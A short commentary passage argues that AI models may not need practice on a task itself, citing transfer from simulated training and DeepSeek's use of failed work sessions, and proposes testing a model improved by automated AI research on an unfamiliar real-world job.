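Reed probably goes too far in treating practice on the task itself as indispensable. Models trained on simulated mechanics got better at exam questions, and models trained on simple games got better at mathematics, so a learning method developed in simulation could be useful outside it. Labs can also draw on real work. DeepSeek already turns its employees' failed work sessions into training tasks, and companies with many customers can collect far more. A fair test of the indirect route would give a model improved by automated research an unfamiliar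 job in the physical world or in business, and measure how much real experience it needed compared with its predecessor. The November measurements cover only AI research.
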